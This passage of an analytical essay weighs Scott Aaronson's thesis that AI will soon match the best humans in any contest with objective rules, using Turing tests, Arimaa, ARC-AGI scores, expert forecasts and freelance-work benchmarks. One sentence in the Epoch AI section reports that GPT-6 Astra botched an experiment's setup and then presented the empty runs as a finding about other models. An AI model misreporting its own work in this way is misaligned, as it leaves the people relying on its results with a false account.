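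Other tests have had mixed results. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, followed Turing's instructions more closely, and only one participant mistook the model, a version of GPT-4, for the person. They call claims that language models have passed premature. But GPT-4 is older than GPT-4.5, so the stricter procedure may not fully explain the difference. In a Finnish test, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), the judges' final verdicts in 36 games were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. The researchers had expected the Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder, but the model met their preset criterion for passing.

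Thirty-six games are too few to establish that people and the model were indistinguishable. In the study, the share of right verdicts exceeded the share of wrong ones by 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.30 to 0.36. At the upper end, the judges would be right about twice as often as wrong. All three studies also measured typical participants, whereas a strict test would use the judges who are best at spotting machines.

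The imitation game also fails Aaronson's condition that a contest have objective rules, since two judges can read the same conversation and disagree. The thesis would therefore not cover the game even without a special exclusion.

### CAPTCHAs and watermarks

A CAPTCHA is a Turing test with a computer as the judge. A website asks visitors to copy some distorted letters or pick out the photographs that contain traffic lights before it lets them in, and a program marks the answer. For distorted letters, a program can also generate the puzzles, so a developer can give an AI unlimited practice with an objective score. Apart from being designed to tell people from machines, which the thesis excludes, this is the kind of contest AI will win according to the thesis, and AI did win it. In 2014 Google announced that software could read even the most difficult distorted text with 99.8% accuracy. Many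 websites now rely on signs other than puzzle-solving, such as how a visitor moves the mouse.

Aaronson's work at OpenAI shows how a test could still tell people from machines even if they were equally skilled. In the autumn of 2022 he devised a watermark that replaces the randomness in a language model's choice of words with numbers computed from a secret key. The model writes as well as before and its text looks the same to readers, but anyone with the key can detect the pattern, so the model loses every contest in which the judge has the key. Aaronson cautioned that knowledgeable users could remove the watermark or produce text without one. He contrasted watermarking with programs that guess from style alone, which were well over 90% accurate when he spoke but would get worse as the models improved.

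### Arimaa

The computer engineer Omar Syed invented Arimaa in 2002, prompted by Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. He wanted a game that people could play with a chess set and enjoy, but that would be difficult for computers. He offered $10,000 for a program that could defeat the top human player before 2020 (Syed, 2015).

In Arimaa, each player has sixteen pieces, from one elephant down to eight rabbits, and wins by getting a rabbit to the far side of the board. Stronger pieces can push, pull or freeze weaker ones, and a piece left undefended on one of four trap squares leaves the board. A turn consists of up to four steps, so a player has about 17,000 legal moves on average, compared with roughly 35 in chess. A program that checks every move and every reply has to consider about 290 million possibilities, compared with about 1,200 in chess. People cope better because each piece moves only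 one square per step, so the position changes slowly and a plan stays useful for many turns.

From 2004, the best Arimaa program each year played three human defenders, and the humans won convincingly every time until 2015. That year David Wu's program SHARP beat them by seven games to two. Wu writes in *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program* that SHARP worked much like a traditional chess program. It looked ahead through moves and replies, skipped any branch it could prove irrelevant, and judged the resulting positions with a carefully hand-built formula. The breakthrough came largely from better ways of guessing which moves to examine first. Wu thought some luck was probably necessary, and a program only as strong as its opponents would score 7–2 or better 9% of the time. He considered SHARP at least close to the top players in strength. Wu later developed the Go program KataGo.

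The rules of Arimaa are the same for people and machines, and SHARP's win shows that Syed's design exploited a weakness in the programs of 2002 rather than a permanent human advantage. The win doesn't support a thesis about the current paradigm, though, because SHARP was not based on deep learning.

### ARC-AGI's coloured grids

The AI researcher François Chollet started the ARC-AGI (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence) series of benchmarks in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the series, and its report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the design rule as "easy for humans, hard for AI". A benchmark built to this rule should show a gap between humans and AI at release, so the first scores reveal little about AI in general, but how long the gap lasts is more informative.

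Each task in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. In a made-up example, the rule is to paint the largest shape red and delete the others. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. This takes no knowledge beyond basic ideas about objects and geometry, and since each task is unique, memorising old solutions doesn't help. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, reports that people need about 30 seconds for a task in the first version and about 300 for one in the second, where several rules may apply in sequence.

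The foundation tested the second version on 400 people. They averaged 66%, but any five to ten of them together had a correct answer for every task (Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*). Testing the thesis requires the best individual's score, which neither figure provides.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Winner of the first competition | about 20% | – |
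| Late 2024 | Best result of that year's competition | 55.5% | – |
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | – | 3% |
| Late 2025 | Poetiq's system, built on Gemini 3 Pro | – | 54% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

The figure for 2024 comes from *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), o3's from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), Poetiq's from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), and the last two rows from ARC Prize's *Results*. Ten models scored exactly 98.5% on the first version, which suggests that the few remaining tasks are flawed.

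Making language models larger barely helped with the first version. Scores rose once models learned to reason at length before answering, as o3 showed in late 2024. Practice probably helped too. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked, millions of times over. The foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not. In its tests, models receive the grids as numbers, each standing for a colour. Google's Gemini 3 matched numbers to the right colours in its reasoning, although the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code.

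### ARC-AGI-3

For the third version, launched in March 2026, the foundation built 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. Only 25 of the games are public, and the foundation made the private ones different so that practising on games like the public ones helps less. The contest tests the ability to learn unfamiliar games quickly, though without the speed and visual detail of commercial video games.

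The foundation paid members of the public to try 414 candidate games, ten people per game, and considered a game only if at least two of the ten finished it at first sight. "Humans can solve 100%" therefore means that some people solved each game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the published logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

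The score depends on how few actions the player needs. If the AI finishes a level in $a$ actions and the human baseline is $h$, it gets

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap slightly above 1. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes a fifteenth of the score and the last a third. The best model at the launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. It would have got that by finishing the first level at human pace in one game out of 13 and achieving nothing else.

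| Model, 2026 | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the standard scores in the last three rows, from results the foundation released on 4 December.

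ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. Before the launch, the foundation had expected that even an AI that could finish the games would need many more actions than people. GPT-6 Astra wrote itself compact notes, almost like algebra, about where the objects were and what each control did. But the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, whereas the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempt.

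### What the two setups change

The two setups use the same model, games and available actions, but differ in how much the model can remember. Current models write long private reasoning before they answer. The standard setup discards this reasoning after every action and passes on only the visible reply. The version that OpenAI examined in July also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold about 42 screens.

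The adapted setup keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and replaces the history with a summary when it gets too long. OpenAI reported that these two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth, because the model no longer had to work out the game again at every move. The foundation replied that it used a uniform setup to compare models fairly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, people disagreed about whether that setup relied on an older interface without features that Claude's interface already had. The foundation now publishes both scores.

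The adapted setup is fairer for comparing AI with people. The human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and no human contest makes players forget their plans after each move. The adapted setup also contains no advice about the games. Earlier attempts to help models used strategies that people wrote for particular games, and these didn't transfer. One raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. The standard setup is still useful for testing how well a model decides what to write down.

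### Whether the thesis needs the exclusion

Aaronson's exclusion is broader than the reason for it. A contest is unfair to machines if the right result depends on whether a person or a machine produced the performance, as it does in an imitation game or a watermark check. But a solution to a grid puzzle or a winning move in Arimaa is equally good whoever finds it. If the thesis excluded only tests of identity, it would also cover Arimaa, reading distorted letters and ARC-AGI. AI has done well at all three, so Aaronson seems to have been more cautious than he needed to be.

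The evidence for this bolder version is still incomplete, because ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure the best human performance. Its baseline is roughly the median among members of the public who finished each level. Testers earned $5 for each game they solved, with no bonus for using fewer actions, so a skilled player with an incentive to use fewer could probably do much better. Given GPT-6 Astra's large lead over the baseline, AI is probably at least close to the best people, but settling the question would take a match against expert puzzle solvers on new games.

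Designers can also build a new test each time an old one falls. That doesn't refute even the bolder version, because the thesis allows AI some years to catch up. Write $A_t(C)$ for the best AI result in contest $C$ at time $t$, and $H(C)$ for the best human result. These two claims can both be true:

$$\text{for every } C \text{ there is a } t \text{ with } A_t(C) \geq H(C)$$

$$\text{for every } t \text{ there is a } C \text{ with } A_t(C) < H(C)$$

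The first is the thesis without its conditions or deadline. The second is that people can always find something they are still better at, perhaps because they only recently invented it.

The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and it designs each version of its test to measure what still separates AI from that. At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It repeated this in September, pointing out that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. That is a reasonable reading of one benchmark, but the gaps are closing faster. The first version lasted about five years, the second at most 15 months before a model passed 85%, and the third about five months before GPT-6 Astra nearly completed it with the adapted setup.

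The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. If a program can check whether an idea works, the test will be another contest of the kind that AI has been winning. If people have to judge whether an idea is new and worthwhile, they may disagree, and the test would then fall outside the thesis, which covers only contests with objective rules.

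## The current paradigm, the number of years, and whether the thesis can be proved wrong

In comment 24 under the talk, Davis told Aaronson that AlphaGeometry was "very far" from the current paradigm, if that meant a language model trained on varied data or a general-purpose AI. He asked whether it counted anyway, and whether three other DeepMind systems did: AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes; AlphaTensor, which looks for faster ways to multiply matrices; and FunSearch, which has a language model write programs and keeps the ones that score best.

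AlphaGeometry combines a hand-programmed theorem prover with a language model. The prover applies the rules of geometry to the known facts until nothing new follows. Many Olympiad problems need an extra point or line that isn't in the figure, and the language model proposes one. Suppose a triangle has two equal sides, and the task is to prove that the angles opposite them are equal. The model proposes the midpoint of the third side. The prover then finds two smaller triangles whose sides match, so their angles match too. If the prover still can't finish a proof, the model proposes another point or line. The model learned to do this from about 100 million machine-generated examples.

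Aaronson answered "yes, absolutely" in comment 28. He counted every high-profile success of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) from the past decade, including hybrids with more traditional methods. That still excludes Deep Blue, the Arimaa program SHARP and the poker program Libratus, none of which used a neural network.

His answer doesn't settle how much the network has to contribute. The chess program Stockfish has used a small neural network to judge positions since 2020, but it was already far stronger than any person before then. A sensible check is to remove the network and see how well the rest of the system performs. AlphaGeometry's prover solved 14 of the 30 test problems alone and 25 with the language model, so the network made a large difference.

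The systems of 2026 qualify by this standard. The models that won Olympiad gold in 2025 weren't even hybrids, unlike the 2024 systems, which The Indian Express' *When machines do math* describes as specialised theorem provers. The Riemann proof did depend on Lean, whose checker is "an older style of computation", according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. But Lean only checked the proof, which Alpöge and Claude found.

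The biggest change since the talk is that developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason at length before they answer. This is better described as a new combination of existing methods than as a new idea, though a strict reader could disagree. AlphaGo had already learned by reinforcement learning, and researchers had been getting language models to reason step by step since 2022.

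### Whether AI needs new ideas

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks aren't enough on their own. In an interview published on 7 November 2026, he said that AI companies no longer rely on making their models bigger, but let the public believe they do. Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026) contrasts this with the view of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In February, Amodei restated his 2017 hypothesis that clever new methods matter little compared with computing power, data and length of training.

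Marcus's main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published more than 500,000 lines of the software that surrounds the model. One study estimated that 98.4% of this code is infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model specifies an action and the program carries it out. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus points to a file of 3,167 lines at the centre of the code, full of hand-written if-then rules. He concludes that the program is good because it combines neural networks with older techniques, and that "the paradigm has changed". The line count is weak evidence for this, because any large program needs a lot of code for files, permissions and errors, and the model's abilities are in its weights, which aren't part of the count.

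He has better evidence in a study from Tufts University on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, or 1,023 for ten disks. A network that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete all of them with a probability of only

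$$0.999^{1023} \approx 0.36$$

while a conventional program of a few lines never makes a mistake. According to Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, the best purely neural model in the study succeeded in 34% of attempts with three blocks, and a hybrid with a conventional planner in 95%. With four blocks, which the hybrid had not seen before, it still managed 78%, and the neural models failed completely.

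Aaronson had already included hybrids in the thesis, so none of this is an objection to it. If Marcus is right, hybrids will win the contests, and the thesis will be true.

Yann LeCun goes further. He left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in November 2025 to found a company called AMI, and in July 2026 he still considered language models a dead end (Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He accepts that they are getting very good at writing code, but says this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all" (The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*). He thinks they lack a lasting memory and any grounding in the physical world.

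AMI has raised $1.03 billion to build world models instead. Such a model takes a summary of the current situation and a possible action, and predicts a summary of what will happen next. A robot can use it to compare actions before choosing one. The model predicts summaries because most details, such as how every leaf on a tree will move, are unpredictable and don't matter. If AMI's models are neural networks trained by gradient descent, any contests they win will count for the current paradigm in Aaronson's broad sense. LeCun's claim is also about human-level intelligence, and AI could win every objective contest without having it.

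OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever, whom Aaronson had cited for his faith in computing power and data, now says that the age of scaling lasted from 2020 to 2025 and that it is "back to the age of research again". Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* replies that scaling still works very well and that there is little hard evidence it will stop soon. The thesis would fail only if AI stayed behind the best humans in some objective contest, and neither view implies that it will.

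François Chollet, who started the ARC-AGI benchmarks, once said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years (reprinted in October in Afifi-Sabet (2026), *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). But in April 2026, when the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, he said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI (Semafor, *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*). By 3 September, the language model GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard setup, as ARC Prize reported. That improvement counts as real progress by the criterion Chollet set in April.

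Aaronson and Chollet had disagreed before. In a 2017 essay on the limits of AI, Chollet cited the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no search method beats blind trial and error on average over all possible problems. Aaronson replied in *Quickies* that the theorem shows nothing useful about the limits of AI. Most of those possible problems are pure noise, whereas real contests have patterns that a method can exploit. In the same post, he wrote that he had to change his own view to be intellectually honest, because a decade earlier it had been far from obvious that known methods would work so well with faster computers and more data. He did not know how much further they would go.

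Marcus compared the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's victory, arguing that it wouldn't carry over to much else. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that the proof needed a brilliant mathematician, Lean, and Mathlib's more than two million lines of formal mathematics, which people had written over several years. He doubts that current AI could have done it alone. He says few other fields have anything similar, because answers in medicine or business are hard to verify. But Claude also writes software and answers questions about contracts, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess.

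Marcus and his opponents roughly agree on where AI will do best. Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Aaronson sets a similar limit by requiring objective rules. The two sides disagree about how much of what matters can be tested.

### How long "a matter of years" is

AI won Olympiad gold 17 months after the February 2024 blog post and got a perfect score 29 months after the post. The table shows how long AI took to match or beat the best people in four contests.

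| Contest | Date | Months after the talk |
|---|---|---|
| Drone racing, Abu Dhabi | April 2025 | 14 |
| ICPC World Finals | September 2025 | 19 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | July 2026 | 29 |
| International Olympiad in Informatics | August 2026 | 30 |

Whether the thesis proves true can depend on the deadline. If Aaronson had written "within two years", it would have been false, because in February 2026 AI's best Olympiad score was still 35, while the best students' was 42, and a person had won the latest AtCoder heuristic final. With a three-year limit, it would have passed both tests months before the deadline.

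The length of the delay also depends on when we start counting. AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II in 2019, and seven years later nobody has reported an AI that reliably beats the best players under human limits. Counted from Aaronson's talk, the delay is under three years. He would evidently accept a longer one, because he stated the thesis in that talk while allowing that Olympiad gold might take another six years, until 2030.

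Experts' dated forecasts are a useful comparison. The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked AI researchers when machines will reach particular milestones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, reported the answers 352 researchers gave in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported the answers 2,778 researchers gave in 2023. The dates below are when the typical forecast gave a 50% chance of success.

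| Milestone | Survey | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2016 | 2020 | Pluribus beat professionals in 2019, though not in that event |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players, seeing only the screen | 2016 | 2022 | Nobody has reported it |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 2016 | 2028 | A humanoid beat the human half-marathon record in 2026 |
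| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2016 | 2050 | A DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on a past paper in 2025, against a top human score of 90 |
| Solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem | 2023 | 2050 | Navier–Stokes with an external force, September 2026 |

The researchers were about right on poker, too optimistic about StarCraft, and wrong by roughly 25 years on mathematics, so these results don't support a general rule that experts expect AI too late. The errors on mathematics are very large, though, and forecasters made a similar one about the Riemann proof. According to Yudkowsky, a week before Alpöge announced the proof, they still expected it in 2035.

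Forecasters who thought about the Olympiad in particular also underestimated AI. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more.

### Why surveys about occupations don't test the thesis

The best-known survey questions are about work. In 2023 the researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. A year earlier, the date had been 2060. When researchers in the 2023 survey were asked about every *occupation* instead, the date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the 69-year gap between the two 2023 dates must come largely from the wording, which is a good reason to distrust both.

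More recent answers are no closer. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

These dates depend on the slowest occupation. Suppose there are 100 occupations, and AI has a 97% chance of mastering each of them by 2035. If the chances are independent, the probability that AI masters all of them by then is only $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$. A forecaster could therefore expect AI to win almost any particular contest soon and still answer 2050. Most occupations have no objective rules for ranking performances, so the thesis doesn't cover them. On the other hand, the 90th percentile is a lower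 standard than the best human. An early date in such a survey would therefore be little evidence for the thesis, and a late date is no evidence against it.

### Phrases that can absorb a failure

Without a deadline, no result could refute the thesis, because an AI that has lost so far might still win next year. If $t_0$ is the starting date and $N$ the number of years allowed, the testable version is

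$$\text{for every qualifying } C:\quad A_{t_0+N}(C) \geq H(C)$$

with $A$ and $H$ standing for the best AI and human results, as before. Even then, a defender could use other phrases to explain away a loss.

| Phrase | Possible excuse | What to fix beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| "suitably objective rules" | The scoring was unreliable | Rules, a judge and an outside audit |
| "specifically constructed to differentiate" | The designer wanted machines to lose | A list of contests that both sides accept |
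| "suitably many examples" | The AI had too little practice | How much practice the contest must be able to supply |
| "only a matter of years" | It needs a few more years | A date |
| "the current paradigm" | A later winner, built on a new invention, still counts | A list of permitted methods |
| "the best human performance" | The champion was lucky, or the AI had already beaten strong players | A named opponent and a long match |

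The audit matters because faults can stay hidden even in a popular test. Notes from the Circus reports that OpenAI gave up the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Less than five months later, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation because about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. By then the best models' score on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. If correct programs could not pass the broken tasks, no legitimate score could have exceeded about 70%.

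When AI hasn't won a contest such as bridge, a defender can also say that nobody has seriously tried, an excuse that doesn't depend on the thesis's wording. Read literally, the thesis predicts that AI will match the best people, so it would be wrong even if AI fell short only for lack of interest. A more charitable reading is that AI would match them if somebody made a serious attempt. Testing that version requires a prize large enough to attract such an attempt.

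### One complete test

StarCraft II is a good choice because AI has come close to the best players without beating them. People made it for other people to play, it has objective rules, and computers can run it. A match could have these terms:

| Term | Specification |
|---|---|
| Contest | One-on-one StarCraft II, with the software version and maps of the latest world championship |
| Examples | Any number of practice games and public replays |
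| AI | Any system that relies on neural networks trained by gradient descent, without human help during play |
| Limits | It sees only what a player's screen shows, takes at most 22 actions in five seconds and reacts no faster than 200 milliseconds |
| Human standard | The reigning world champion, who gets a month to study 1,000 of the AI's games and a bonus for each win |
| Judge | The game decides who has won, and tournament referees enforce the limits |
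| Length | 100 games over 20 days, with any draws replayed |
| Deadline | 31 December 2030 |

The contest can provide enough practice even by the generous standard of 10,000 human careers, or about 41,700 years of play. OpenAI Five practiced Dota 2 for slightly longer than that.

Fifty or more wins for the AI would support the thesis, and 41 or fewer would count against it. An AI exactly as good as the champion would win so few games only 4.4% of the time, whereas one with a true winning rate of 30% would do so about 99% of the time. If the AI wins 42 to 49 games, the match is inconclusive and the two sides should play another. The test is less sensitive to small differences, since an AI with a true winning rate of 40% would win 41 or fewer only about 62% of the time.

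As Aaronson stated it, the thesis covers every qualifying contest, so one clear loss would refute it. A defender could then weaken the claim to *nearly* every such contest. That is a reasonable forecast, but it is a different one and needs its own test. For example, the two sides could name 20 contests in advance and agree that AI must win 18 of them.

### How Aaronson read the events of 2026

In his post of 15 September 2026, Aaronson returned to the complaint that had led to his thesis, though he didn't mention the thesis itself. He attacked a "neverending shell game" in which people say that of course AI can now solve Millennium Prize Problems, that nobody ever denied it, and that they will reconsider when it does the next thing. He instead imagined sending the news of the past few weeks back twenty years, and concluded that he would have seen it then as the start of a singularity, a period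 in which AI transforms the world at an accelerating pace. He added that the singularity was "wildly unevenly distributed", since he still unloaded the dishwasher himself.

This thought experiment is meant to stop people from changing the standard after AI meets it, but it relies on his memory of what he would have said in 2006. His written record is better evidence. In 2017 he didn't know how far the known methods would go, and in the 2024 talk he still listed the possibility that progress would fizzle out and later models would seem like just better versions of GPT-4. He now also concedes that Yudkowsky was right, and he was wrong, about which challenge would be the greatest of their lifetimes.

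Part of his evidence came from his own field, where he reported that long-standing problems were being solved every day. Aaronson's *Archive for the ‘The Fate of Humanity’ Category* (2026) lists several results that people had obtained with AI. He corrected one entry, about a conjecture he had helped to formulate, after a reader told him that the researchers had used AI only for proofreading and similar tasks. Even an expert can give AI too much credit when so many results arrive at once, although one wrong entry barely weakens a long list. He thought people were losing their lead at proving and disproving conjectures, but still wanted mathematicians to keep human understanding at the centre of their work.

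By November, Aaronson had become cautious about forecasting in years. At a dinner on the 19th, somebody asked him whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls replying that one shouldn't be sure of such things anymore. He learned of Alpöge's proof the next morning.

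## From winning contests to doing a job

Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and Ataraxos beat the Stratego champion, but Ataraxos can't do anything except play Stratego. The thesis counts both results, because it allows a different system to win each contest. Write $R_s(C)$ for the result of system $s$ in contest $C$, and let $H(C)$ again be the best human result. Without its conditions and deadline, the thesis is the first of these claims, while a machine with general ability would have to satisfy the second:

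$$\text{for every } C \text{ there is an } s \text{ with } R_s(C) \geq H(C)$$

$$\text{there is an } s \text{ such that, for every } C,\; R_s(C) \geq H(C)$$

For a fixed list of contests, it hardly matters whether one system wins them all or a different system wins each. A developer can put all the winning systems into one package, along with a program that recognises the contest and starts the right one. A language model that can run Stockfish plays chess as well as Stockfish. The package fails when a task comes up that nobody prepared for, or when nobody says which contest is on, and both happen often at work. A customer's complaint may call for a repair, a refund or just a phone call, and whoever reads it has to work out which.

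Even the second claim covers only contests, and much of what people do at work has no score. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* uses a looser standard for general intelligence: an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. It concludes that Claude Fable 5.2 almost meets this standard, but adds that in most jobs, using a computer is only one of many tasks. The thesis doesn't imply that AI will do more and more of the work of doctors, lawyers, scientists and illustrators, though Aaronson took this for granted in his 2024 talk and may well be right.

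### A software engineer's tasks

Software engineering should be one of the easiest occupations for AI to take over, since so much of it happens on a computer and programs can test other programs. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) divides it into three layers: deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it. The table groups tasks by these layers and describes how each might be scored.

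| Task | Layer | Possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what customers need | Decide | None until they have used the product |
| Writing the specification | Decide | Colleagues' opinions, which may differ |
| Writing and debugging code | Execute | Automatic tests |
| Connecting the program to a customer's systems | Deliver | Whether it works there |
| Maintaining it | Deliver | Faults and costs over several years |
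| Understanding it well enough to answer for it | Deliver | None |

Programming contests test only the middle layer. The organisers write the specification, and nobody has to maintain the winning program afterwards.

Narayanan guesses that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work to begin with. If AI did that part instantly and nothing else changed, three days' work would take two, so an engineer would get

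$$\frac{1}{1 - \frac{1}{3}} = 1.5$$

times as much done. He thinks the other two layers are not shrinking and may be growing, because somebody has to specify and check all the extra code. If AI also halved the time they take, however, the same work would take one day instead of three. The dispute is therefore mostly about those two layers.

### Real freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 whole projects instead of single tasks. Professionals, mostly freelancers on the platform Upwork, had already completed the projects, which include architectural plans, animated advertisements, data analysis and small games. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The AI gets the brief and the files the professional started from, and has to produce the finished work.

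Three people then compare the AI's result with the professional's. Each decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well as the professional. Mazeika and colleagues had considered detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

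The judges' reported agreement rate was 94.4%, but high agreement is easy to reach when almost all the work fails. Two judges who each accepted a random 2.5% of the work would agree about 95% of the time. We can therefore learn little from this figure about how judges handle close calls, which are much more common now that the scores are higher.

| System | Projects passed, out of 240 | Automation rate |
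|---|---|---|
| Manus, October 2025 | 6 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 99 | 41.3% |

The second to fourth scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the last three come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. With 240 projects, the margin of error on the last score runs from about 35% to 47%, so the improvement is far too large to be due to chance.

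Some of the improvement comes from a better setup for the AI. By mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale AI, was giving each model a desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise its drafts. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. This is a fair way to test what AI can do, since freelancers also have proper software and check their own work, but the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the models themselves.

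Long projects were no harder for the AI than short ones. Models finished in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music and at testing a game by playing it, both of which a skilled person can do quickly. A job that includes both kinds of task still needs a person, even if AI can do the tasks that take up most of the hours.

The index also leaves out the parts of freelance work that are hardest to score. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, teamwork, projects that involve talking to the client, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They warn that an AI scoring 100% could still be worse than people at the excluded work. Finding out what the client wants is part of an ordinary commission, but for the index, the professional who did each project supplied the brief, and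 the team checked that it was complete.

Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. It counts that as failure because a manager would have rejected or revised the work on every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented this as a finding about the models' abilities. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that, a month later, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra did not meet the employee standard either.

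Epoch AI's scores understate progress in one respect. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates it. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered, AI will always look unready on the test.

### Two studies of programmers

Another approach is to study what happens when people in an occupation start using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The study counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. The average developer's monthly total rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3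 in April 2026.

That comparison could also reflect anything else that changed at the company. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and estimated what would have happened anyway from coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months. For example, if a developer's output rises by 40% while those coworkers' output rises by 10%, the estimated effect is $1.4/1.1 \approx 1.27$, or a 27% increase. Their main estimate, at the level of AI use in April 2026, was a 46% increase. Two stricter methods gave averages of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero, though they argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

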